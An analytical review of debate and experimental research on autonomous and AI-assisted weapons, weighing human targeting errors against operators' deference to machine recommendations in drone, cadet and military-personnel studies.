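Soldiers rarely have the relevant facts or the time to weigh them, with or without software, but the critics compare operators with a person who has both. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that opponents of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on that reasoning. According to Heller, decades of psychological research show that no such soldier exists.

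Heller takes an example from Human Rights Watch, in which children play with realistic toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother looks on. Human Rights Watch thinks a person would recognise the fear and the game, and a machine might not. Heller accepts that the case calls for human understanding, but describes a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, has just seen a friend die and meets the children in the middle of a battle. Despite being capable of a good decision, that recruit may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or fire by reflex.

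### How people decide without a machine's advice

Several of the experiments Heller relies on tested snap decisions to shoot. Joshua Correll and colleagues showed participants glimpses of Black and white men who held a gun or something harmless, such as a phone or a wallet. Participants shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from phones equally well whether the man was Black or white, but they needed less certainty before they shot a Black man. Kevin Fleming and colleagues ran a similar test on American military cadets, who saw a face before each glimpse of a tool or a gun. The cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole had students hold a gun or a ball while they judged what men in pictures were carrying, and the students holding a gun were more likely to report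 that the men had guns.

Tiredness and fear made such mistakes more common. In one study, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at something they shouldn't have. In another, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues made police officers very anxious and showed them suspects who either had a gun or were surrendering. The officers' error rate almost doubled, to nearly 20%.

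These results are a problem for the critics because most of the errors were toward using force, and no machine was recommending it. (In a later experiment, Australian cadets often shot at unarmed figures however a machine labelled them.) But the results come mostly from tasks that resemble an infantry patrol or a police stop. Two other studies used tasks closer to the work of an air-defence crew. In one, operators of the American Patriot missile system watched aircraft whose movements gave conflicting signs of being friendly or hostile. The earlier a misleading sign appeared, the more likely the operators were to rely on it. In the other, officers trained in defending ships against aircraft used radar emissions, flight schedules and radio replies to judge the threat from incoming planes in six 18-minute scenarios. They gave early evidence too much weight, ignored how common each kind of aircraft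 was and remembered best what supported their conclusion. Experienced officers did no better than trainees. This counts against the hope, which Heller attributes to Sharkey, that better training will solve the problem.

The Patriot operators made the mistakes of both attacking friends and sparing enemies, so their results do not show a bias toward force. They also were not unaided in the ordinary sense, since nobody can watch a distant aircraft without radar. For most of these weapons, "unaided" can only mean without a particular function, such as labeling tracked objects by type or listing them by rank.

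Real strikes have gone wrong in similar ways. In 2015 American forces mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban base and attacked it, killing dozens of people. According to an analysis Heller cites, they treated the building's arches as confirmation because a nearby Taliban base had similar ones, even though arches are common in the region. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The military expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model, and the drone's operators discounted signs that they had the wrong one. Neither account attributes the mistake to a machine's recommendation.

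The available statistics don't measure how often people misidentify targets. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), report that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan, and Heller's own article cites an estimate of 70% for civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. These are shares of the harm done, and they can't be converted into an error rate because nobody counted the correct identifications. A share can also be high for reasons unrelated to judgement. Trabucco and Heller note that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, but that share is high partly because all other causes accounted for only eight.

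### How automation could restrain force

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines could follow the laws of war better than most soldiers do. His first reason, as Trabucco and Heller summarise it, is that a machine does not need to protect itself. Soldiers at a checkpoint who suspect that an approaching car carries a bomb have a motive to fire before they are sure, because waiting could kill them. An uncrewed vehicle can let the car come closer and gather more information, because the army would lose a vehicle rather than soldiers if the suspicion was right.

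Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors than human eyes and to combine information from more sources, faster. Machines feel no fear, hatred or exhaustion, and they aren't prone to "scenario fulfillment", in which people in battle disregard information that contradicts their expectations. A machine working alongside soldiers could also record their violations of the law. It could do this without choosing any targets, and the benefit fits the evidence that people check automation more carefully when they have to account for their decisions.

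Of these benefits, better information most clearly applies to partly autonomous weapons, which still have a crew. A display that correctly shows "civilian aircraft" may stop a frightened crew from firing. Operators are freed from having to protect themselves only when they are out of danger, and a remotely piloted aircraft achieves that without any software that picks targets. A Patriot crew under attack stays in danger however much of its work the software does. Having more time to decide also depends on more than the software. A drone that can circle for an hour gives its operator an hour to make sure of a target, but only if commanders don't use that hour to attack something else.

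Arkin's reasons are mostly predictions. Trabucco and Heller wrote in 2022 that nobody had systematically compared people and machines on compliance with the law. They proposed that researchers list the mental tasks a legal rule demands, measure how well soldiers and machines perform each one, estimate how much both could improve, and identify the situations in which one does better. In their example, women are cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where the enemy has attacked before. An attacker has to recognise that the women are wearing ordinary clothing without military insignia, and to tell grass-cutting from digging a fighting position and a sickle from a rifle. Stress, divided attention or holding a gun could impair a soldier's judgement on any of these points. Trabucco and Heller conclude only that machines may eventually do better in some situations.

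### What the critics reply

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, deny that critics of autonomous weapons assume that soldiers behave well, and argue that Heller idealises the machine. They trace two of the accuracy figures in Heller's article to companies. The figure of 94.78% for object recognition comes from a technology firm's own material, and "nearly 95%" for spotting weapons comes from a promotional video for a product that finds concealed guns in shopping malls and hotels. Software has improved since, but the objection would still apply to a newer product that nobody had tested amid smoke, camouflage and deliberate deception.

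Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answers that the argument doesn't need any fixed level of accuracy. A state may use an autonomous weapon only where the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would, and the state has to show that it does. Weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. This position is more modest and harder to reject than the original article's claim that it was "only a matter of time".

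Another reply is that human errors are scattered, whereas a flaw in software repeats in every unit that uses it. Suppose that each of 100 crews has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a farmer's irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher. On average, five will make the mistake. If they all rely on one classifier that has a 5% chance of containing this flaw, either all of them will make the mistake or none will. The average is still five, so scattered errors do not in themselves mean fewer deaths, but they are easier to catch. Two independent crews will both be wrong only once in 400 cases, while a second crew using the same flawed classifier will falsely confirm the first crew's mistake. On the other hand, an engineer who finds the flaw can correct it in every unit at once, which nobody can do for 100 tired crews. Heller's evidence also suggests that human errors may be less scattered than this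 reply assumes. The cadets who saw guns in the wrong people's hands shared a stereotype, and people who share a stereotype tend to make the same mistakes.

A third reply is that hesitation and refusal are forms of restraint. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that machines may be more precise and more law-abiding than soldiers. They object that the law of war permits but does not require attacks on legitimate targets, and that people sometimes decline to attack, while a machine would systematically use force up to the legal limit. Almeida, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Right for Machine Hesitation*, similarly warns that such weapons make violence less hesitant, and proposes a human right to hesitation. Arkin counts machines' lack of passion as a merit, but Renic and Schwarz see it as part of the danger. They worry that applying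 force dispassionately and systematically leads to more violence, a concern they trace to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders.

Heller doubts that mercy saves many people. It can't prevent mistaken killings, since a soldier who takes a civilian for an attacker doesn't know there is a civilian to spare. Soldiers have little chance to feel it when the target is a smudge on a screen. And by one estimate from the Vietnam War, about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. Mercy can also lead to deaths later. At Anzio in 1944, British soldiers noticed a German enjoying the spring day in full view of their guns. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him off. Their sergeant said they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends where their trenches were.

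The Anzio case also shows why it can be hard to judge whether force is unnecessary. The soldiers knew what they were looking at and had time to argue about it, so they come close to the informed person in the definition, and they held back. But the sergeant knew the same facts and would have fired. The soldiers may have overlooked the trenches, but if they instead thought sparing the man was worth the risk, then informed people can disagree about whether force is necessary, and a panel of independent officers would be divided. Critics can rely most safely on cases such as the Kunduz hospital, where almost nobody who knew the facts would have attacked.

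In a partly autonomous system, a person can still refuse to use force, so Shany and Shereshevsky's objection applies only to the extent that automation reduces the opportunity to refuse. Bo (2025) addresses this concern in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. Bo thinks that asking whether people or machines are better misses the point, because most armed forces combine them. The people who label training data and choose what counts as suspicious build their own assumptions into the software, and its output then influences operators' decisions. Human bias therefore remains, and the software can add its makers' biases to those of its user. The resulting errors can compound each other.

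The Patriot experiment suggests one way this could happen. Operators gave too much weight to the first misleading sign they saw, and in many modern systems the first thing an operator sees is a machine's label. This weakness makes people unreliable without the aid, and it would also make them slow to abandon the aid's mistakes. But an accurate early label would protect them from misleading signs later. As Heller says in reply to Bo, whether such software helps or hampers its users is an empirical question.

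Heller does not defend partly autonomous weapons, and argues in the 2023 article that operators who supervise a machine trust it too much, trust it too little, or can't stay attentive long enough to step in. Heller's example of too little trust is the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew ignored correct data from its combat system before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The critics agree with much of this, but they want to strengthen the operator's control, while Heller would give it up in favour of what Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Under that approach, people choose lawful targets and confirm that the weapon can attack them properly before the fighting starts, when they are calm. But they can still lack relevant facts, since nobody who certified an air-defence battery last year could have known about a medical flight whose plan was filed this morning.

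### Three baselines

Much of this dispute arises because the two sides use different comparisons. Someone judging a strike might compare the operator's decision with the one an ideal, informed person would make, or with the one the same operator would make without the aid or with a better aid. The same strike can look different under each comparison.

Heller retells a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. An air commander is hunting three enemy officials. Credible intelligence places three men in tan uniforms in a white Jeep with a black roof, on the highway to the border. A decision-support system indicates that the officials are probably using such a Jeep, so the commander sends a drone to destroy one, but it is carrying civilians. The commander has not asked how many vehicles in the area fit the description, and most of them do. To add invented numbers,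 suppose the highway carries 200 vehicles and 120 of them match. Without other information, the chance that any one matching Jeep holds the officials is less than 1%.

| Compared with | What would probably have happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An informed person with time to think | No strike until someone had identified the passengers | The force was unnecessary |
| The same commander without the software | The same strike, because the intelligence report already described the Jeep | The software did not cause the error |
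| The same commander with better software | No strike, if the screen had shown that 120 vehicles matched | A better design could have prevented it |

The critics' claim depends on both of the first two baselines. Force is unnecessary if an informed person would not have used it, and a weapon makes operators use such force only if they would have held back without the automation. The Jeep strike meets the first condition but not the second. It might have met both if the report would have taken an hour longer to reach the commander without the software, because the Jeep might have crossed the border by then. Anyone who uses the second baseline therefore has to specify what else would have been different without the automation. They must also count the strikes that the software prevented, since on another day it might have stopped this commander from bombing a bus.

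The ideal informed person is the right ethical standard for deciding whether people died needlessly, and a standard can be useful even if nobody meets it. Heller's objection therefore refutes only the inference that if an aided operator fell short, an unaided one would have done better.

Procurement officials need the other two baselines. The Belfer Center's *Ethical Imperatives for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2020) proposes judging machines against known human error rates under similar conditions, so they would have to be better than people but not perfect. Bo points out, however, that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* adds that a machine's reliability can't be compared directly with a person's, because it depends on who is using the machine and where. A buyer would do better to test whole crews on the same cases, with and without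 the aid. Even this test can mislead if it measures only error rates. A staff that halves its error rate but attacks six times as many targets carries out three times as many wrongful strikes. An aid that beats the unaided crew may also be a poor purchase if a cheap change, such as displaying the number of matching vehicles, would halve the remaining errors.

The law doesn't exactly match any of the three. The legal standard is what a commander could reasonably have known and done at the time, which is less than an ideal person would know but may be more than this commander made the effort to learn. The better aid matters legally if it was already available. For example, if the commander could have had the vehicle count in a minute, not asking for it looks like a missed precaution.

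## Experiments in which people followed the machine

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people catch a machine's mistakes by having a robot give them random advice during a simulated drone mission. When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their decision about whether to kill in more than 60% of cases.

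### A robot that disagreed at random

Each participant flew a simulated drone to twelve sites. At each site, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appeared for about two-thirds of a second each. Every photograph carried either a checkmark, which meant enemies, or a tilde, which meant civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered and rated their confidence again. After hearing whether the robot agreed with this second answer, the participant either fired a missile or withdrew.

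The robot could not process the photographs. Its program made it disagree with half of the participants' first answers, whether they were right or wrong. Participants did not know this, but the robot told them in its scripted introduction that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. To make the stakes vivid, the experimenters showed them pictures of children and of the destruction after a drone strike. They also explained that surviving enemies would kill civilians, so a participant could not protect everyone by never firing.

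| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 American adults online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Acted against their first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

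Acting against the first identification means firing at a site the participant first identified as civilian, or sparing one they first identified as enemy. When the robot agreed, participants kept their identification about 98% of the time, so they rarely changed their minds for reasons other than the robot's disagreement.

In the second experiment, participants did worse than chance when the robot contradicted them. If someone is right 65% of the time and the robot disagrees at random, the robot is wrong in about 65% of the disagreements. Someone who always gave way would therefore be right in only about 35% of them.

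The robot's body made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a screen. Both versions responded to what participants did with scripted lines such as "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?" The second experiment included a plain machine that gave its opinions only in a text box. Participants changed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements with it, compared with 67.9% for the humanoid. This makes the result more relevant to weapons, because a targeting display looks much more like a text box than a talking robot.

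Uncertainty explains much of the switching. In the first experiment, participants who changed their identification had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Those who switched were no more confident afterwards, so they seem to have followed the robot without being convinced by it. When the robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

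Participants also switched more often if they thought the robot was intelligent. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring was sensible if they believed the robot was better, much as Douer and Meyer's ideal operator defers to a machine that is far better at telling targets from harmless objects. Their belief was wrong, but they had little chance to correct it because nobody told them which answers had been right. They still used some judgement of their own, since they were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one.

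### Which way the mistakes went

These results are good evidence for the critics' second premise, that operators do not restore what has gone missing. They are much weaker evidence for the third, that the resulting errors lean toward force. The robot was as likely to contradict "civilian" answers as "enemy" ones, so its advice pushed participants toward firing in some trials and toward withdrawing in others. Any overall lean had to come from the participants, who leaned toward restraint. In both experiments they gave up "enemy" identifications more readily than "civilian" ones, and the difference was larger when they decided whether to fire. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, and suggest that bad advice to harm people may be less persuasive than bad advice to spare them.

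That reluctance may disappear in combat. Nobody was shooting at the participants, and in an experiment by Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, police officers who had been deliberately frightened shot more surrendering suspects than calm officers did.

Leaning toward restraint also doesn't prevent unnecessary force. The accuracy figures combine two errors, mistaking civilians for enemies and mistaking enemies for civilians. This example separates them. Suppose people look at 200 sites, half with enemies and half with civilians, and identify 72% of each correctly. They keep their answer when a machine agrees. When it contradicts them, they give up 63% of their "enemy" answers and 53% of their "civilian" answers. These two rates are invented, but they average 58%, as in the first experiment.

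| Machine's advice | Sites called "enemy" | Civilian sites among them | Enemy sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 28 | 28 |
| Disagrees with half the answers at random | 95 | 38 | 43 |
| Correct 90% of the time | 97 | 16 | 19 |
| "Enemy" every time | 153 | 66 | 13 |

With random advice, people would attack slightly fewer sites, but ten more of those sites would contain civilians. Deferring to a poor machine therefore produces unnecessary force even among people who are reluctant to kill. The same tendency to defer reduces unnecessary force when the machine is right 90% of the time, cutting the number of civilian sites they would attack from 28 to 16.

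The last row is an exaggerated version of a system that mostly nominates targets. Every contradiction pushes people toward "enemy", and the number of civilian sites called "enemy" more than doubles. People's reluctance does little to stop this, because they still give up more than half of their "civilian" answers. Real targeting software doesn't flag every building, and an operator may treat the lack of a flag as a reason to leave a building alone. But an explicit nomination and the lack of one may not be equally persuasive. Holbrook and colleagues' robot gave an opinion on every site, so their work doesn't show whether they are.

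Some evidence from outside the military suggests that one-sided advice can overcome people's initial leanings. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* describes experiments in which some participants received simulated AI recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes and others received recommendations that went against them. Both groups started with similar patterns of choice, and each then moved sharply toward the bias in its own recommendations. A second experiment with twice as many people in each group produced the same result. If targeting works in a similar way, the software's usual recommendations will matter more than whether its users start out cautious.

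Participants in the drone experiments also had an advantage that many analysts lack: they had to commit to an answer before they heard the robot's. An analyst who opens a file already scored seven out of ten has no earlier answer to defend. Analysts in the field could therefore defer to the machine more than participants did in the laboratory.

### Cadets and an adviser they knew

Participants in the drone experiments met their robot for a single session and had to judge a question of fact. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied advice about values from an adviser that people had worked with for months. They assigned 41 US military cadets to a robot adviser and 21 to a human one during a three-month course. Both kinds of adviser helped to gather intelligence, validate targets and analyse threats in simulated command-and-control exercises.

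The cadets then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' on a five-point scale. At 1, all the civilians lived and all the soldiers died, with about six million deaths in total. At 5, all the soldiers lived and all the civilians died, with about four million deaths in total. The cadets first chose without advice. Their adviser then recommended, in writing, that they minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and they chose again. Finally, the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

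About 48% of the cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation, and the median answer moved from 2 to 3. The share who changed was 49% with the robot and 48% with the human. Of the 30 cadets who had changed, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 of the 30 ended with their original answer.

A machine's advice can influence people's life-and-death decisions, but in this experiment it had no more influence than a person's advice. If a human staff officer who gives the same bad advice has the same effect, then the problem is advice in general, and replacing the software with another officer would not solve it. Automation could still make matters worse by supplying far more advice than any officer could, or by repeating the same mistake everywhere.

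The sample is too small to show that the two advisers were equally persuasive. With groups of 41 and 21, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that reconsidered the question without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because somebody asked them again and pointed to a different consideration. The cadets' explanations fit this possibility. They said they were just following the adviser in no more than 8% of responses at either stage. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and many argued from the number of lives saved or from the duty of soldiers to bear the risks of war.

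About a third of the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at first, and only one protected them less. This is weak evidence of a bias toward restraint, because the advice to protect civilians always came last. If the order had been reversed, the cadets might have ended up protecting civilians less than they had at first.

Wolff's doctoral thesis on moral advice also found that AI and human advisers were about equally influential, across nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Advice to respect a moral rule changed people's choices, whereas advice to save the most lives had little effect. Yet advice to save the most lives swayed nearly half of the cadets, so how persuasive a recommendation is seems to depend a good deal on the audience and the dilemma.

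An experiment on perception had a different result. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Participants then saw an answer from an AI or another person and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of disagreements with an AI and 11% of disagreements with another person.

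To find out why, the experimenters swapped the labels. Participants changed their minds in 17% of disagreements when told that the AI's answers came from a person, and in 32% when told that a person's answers came from an AI. Most of the difference therefore came from what participants believed about the source. This is compatible with the cadets' results if people defer to whichever adviser they think is more competent. The other person in the faces experiment was a stranger doing the same task, while the cadets' human adviser was supposed to be an expert and had worked with them for three months. So software may gain the most influence when the alternative is a colleague with no better view of the evidence.

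### Errors that outlasted the aid

A bad recommendation may also affect decisions that people later make alone. Vicente and Matute tested this with a made-up disease in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023). Participants saw squares of simulated tissue containing dark and light cells and had to say whether a patient was ill. For half of them, more dark cells than light meant illness, and for the other half it was the reverse. After some practice, people working alone made few mistakes.

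Some participants received recommendations from a simulated AI, which were correct for 50 of the 60 samples. The AI was wrong about the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it.

In the second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, all participants then worked without the AI. Those who had used it had misclassified 35% of the critical samples with it, and they still misclassified 18% without it. Participants who had never had an AI misclassified about 5%. The experimenters also added some new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. People who had used the AI were more likely to classify these in the direction of its error, so they had apparently learned a general tendency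 as well as some particular answers.

The third experiment, with 197 people, reversed the order for half of the participants. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of the critical samples with it and 33% without it. Those who started alone misclassified only 7%, but their rate rose to 37% when the AI was introduced. Vicente and Matute had expected practice without the AI to protect people, but it did not. Vallor's account of fading skills offers some hope that officers who once did the work by hand will catch more of a machine's mistakes. The experiment is only weak evidence against this, because forty trials with coloured squares are hardly comparable to years of building target files.

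Noticing errors was not enough either. In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the AI's recommendations. Still, people rejected most of the wrong recommendations in all three experiments, whereas participants in the drone experiments usually deferred to the machine. This is probably because the tissue samples stayed on the screen, so anyone who looked closely could see which colour was more common, while drone participants had to rely on a fading memory. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* describes simulated battlefield scenes simple enough for participants to trust what they saw, in which AI assistance did not significantly affect decisions to shoot.

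The task was medical, but the result suggests that correcting a flawed classifier in every unit may not be enough. Operators who have spent months looking at labels that wrongly identified irrigation pipes as rocket launchers may keep making the same mistake after the fix. Vicente and Matute tested people without the AI in the same session in which they had used it, so how long the mistake would persist is unknown.

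An error that operators inherit from a machine can increase their use of force only if it favors attacking. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) compared an AI that wrongly reported illness with one that wrongly reported health. In one experiment, participants who received no warning about AI errors misclassified 35% of the critical samples when the AI wrongly reported illness and 24% when it wrongly reported health. However, the overall effect of the type of error was not statistically significant in that experiment or in a follow-up with 243 people.

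Even a clear difference would have been hard to apply to weapons. A false positive in medicine is usually the cautious mistake, since a doctor can order another test, but in targeting it can kill a civilian. Warnings reduced the number of errors people copied from the AI, but people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it.

Glickman and Sharot found that a machine has to be wrong in a consistent direction to change how people judge for themselves. They asked 120 people to estimate what share of the dots on a screen was moving to the right. Each person worked with three algorithms in turn: an accurate one, one whose estimates were about 25 percentage points too high on average, and one whose errors were equally large but went in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they could not copy it.

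With the biased algorithm, participants' average estimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. It did not change significantly with the erratic algorithm, and estimates became more accurate with the accurate one. The shift caused by the biased algorithm was small, but in a follow-up with 50 people who used only that algorithm, it averaged 5 points and grew over time. Participants also thought the biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although both had influenced them equally.

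Holbrook and colleagues' robot resembled the erratic algorithm. It could ruin individual decisions, but its errors had no consistent pattern for participants to learn. Software that repeatedly overrates the same kind of suspect would be more like the biased algorithm, and might gradually make an analyst more suspicious of such people even before seeing the software's score. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments was choosing military targets, but it is the most direct way to connect the experiments to the critics' claim that errors tend to favor using force.

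### Students, simulations and missing commanders

Most participants were students or online volunteers. Tossell and colleagues' cadets were closer to the people who will use these systems, but they were 19 years old on average and still in training. *Split-Second Decisions* describes a more military test, in which cadets and officers played drone operators deciding whether to bomb a position. They followed wrong and morally questionable recommendations more often when they had AI support, even though some were obviously wrong. Time pressure did not increase this effect, which is evidence against the theory that short deadlines make operators defer, at least over the range of deadlines tested. Military participants in some other experiments resisted or ignored the machine, partly because their tasks and the advice they received were different.

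The stakes were also imaginary. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real procedures for identifying threats, and that they designed it to make people feel the gravity of the decision. With real lives at stake, an operator might check more carefully, but might also be more anxious to share the decision with a machine or more afraid of letting an attacker escape. The experiments can't show which of these effects would be strongest.

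The drone experiments gave participants no feedback, which is realistic for some military work but not all. An air-defence crew would soon stop trusting software that contradicted half of the crew's correct identifications in training, so the experiments probably exaggerate deference to a machine that poor. But staff who choose targets from phone records may never learn whether a man who was killed was a fighter. Like the participants, they can go on believing a machine is competent because they don't find out when it is wrong.

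Finally, participants decided alone. They had no rules of engagement, no colleague to question them and no superior who might later ask for an explanation. The experiments therefore test deference to a machine but not most of the social pressures that critics say automation weakens. An analyst might defer less than these participants did if a commander demanded to see the evidence behind each nomination, but might defer more, almost always in favour of attacking, if the commander demanded fifty targets by nightfall.

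## Military samples that resisted or ignored the machine

Soldiers and cadets do not always defer to a machine as readily as the volunteers in the drone experiments did. In three studies, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when software recommended it than when a human analyst did, American cadets seldom accepted wrong advice about aircraft, and Australian cadets made much the same decisions about whether to shoot regardless of the labels on their screens. These results count against the prediction that operators will approve almost anything a machine proposes. They are weaker evidence that operators avoid unnecessary force, because someone can ignore a machine and still shoot the wrong person.

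### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

The largest of the three studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

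*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, describes a plan for a similar experiment, in which military personnel would judge intelligence about a target from either an AI or human analysts. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment with Gross and Shandler whose results match the abstract, so the three almost certainly wrote the paper. Participants approved strikes more readily if the information came from an intelligence officer rather than software. The gap disappeared when participants had more detailed information, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

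The participants were most reluctant to rely on the computer when many bystanders might die, which is when a mistaken approval does the most harm. This fits poorly with the theory of moral buffers. If a computer made killing feel like somebody else's decision, the participants should have approved its strikes at least as readily as an analyst's.

However, the comparison between software and analysts can't show whether participants approved too many strikes overall. Suppose fully informed officers would approve 50 of 100 proposed strikes, but participants approve 70 when an analyst recommends them and 60 when software does. The participants trust the software less than the analyst, but they still approve ten too many of its strikes. To detect automation bias in the strict sense, researchers need to include recommendations they know to be wrong.

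It is also unclear whether closing the gap is an improvement. The gap could close because participants approve more strikes proposed by the software or fewer proposed by the analysts. In the first case, the explanations have increased the use of force, which is good only if an informed person would order the additional strikes.

Some influences on approval had nothing to do with the adviser. A commenter on Schneier's post, summarising the paper's tables, listed vengefulness toward the adversary, being male and conservative politics among the traits associated with approving more strikes. A vengeful officer may approve too many strikes whether a machine or a colleague proposes them.

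Even a strong aversion to software would not stop the number of strikes from rising. Shereshevsky considers scale the more serious risk, and compares human analysts who identify 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If commanders approved 80% of the analysts' targets but only 40% of the software's, they would approve about 7,300 strikes a year instead of 80.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

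The best military experiment for direct evidence about wrong advice is in *What is Human in Judgment?* by Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026). They asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

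Participants could tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In the easier five of those ten, they could still work out the answer from a guide. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

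| | West Point cadets | Young members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

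The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones, mainly because the AI was wrong in only about half of the rounds. The adjustment also accounts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI.

The adjusted rates still understate how often people gave way when the AI contradicted a correct answer, because some people had already made the same mistake as the AI. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their answers in the practice rounds, wrong advice contradicted a correct answer about 200 times, and the cadets gave way in 20 of those cases, or 10%. The same calculation gives about 35% for the public. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds were easier, but the cadets' rate is far below that in the drone experiments, where participants changed their answers in about 60% of disagreements.

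Kahn and colleagues call it algorithm aversion when someone does not switch after correct advice, and they conclude that this was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But many of the cadets they counted may have had no reason to switch, because they had already identified the aircraft correctly and the AI agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The advice was correct in about 258, and the researchers counted 229 of these as aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

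The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when testing was said to be still under way (4.6%). Whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% against 6.1%). The young members of the public responded little to either distinction. Asking how well a system has performed in tests is a good habit, but in this experiment the advisers were equally unreliable however they were described. Operators could likewise place undeserved trust in a targeting system in a crowded city because it did well on a test range.

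Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably contributed to the difference between them and the public, but the experiment did not test this because it had no untrained cadets for comparison. West Point teaches all cadets about AI, and the cadets scored about twice as high as the public on AI knowledge. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. The cadets were also more often male, all attended one American academy, and took part three years later than the public, by which time AI tools were much more common. The public scored 52% in practice, little better than guessing, which suggests that many of them had not understood the task or were not trying hard. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference between the groups, but it can't correct for all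 the other ways in which West Point cadets differ from the public.

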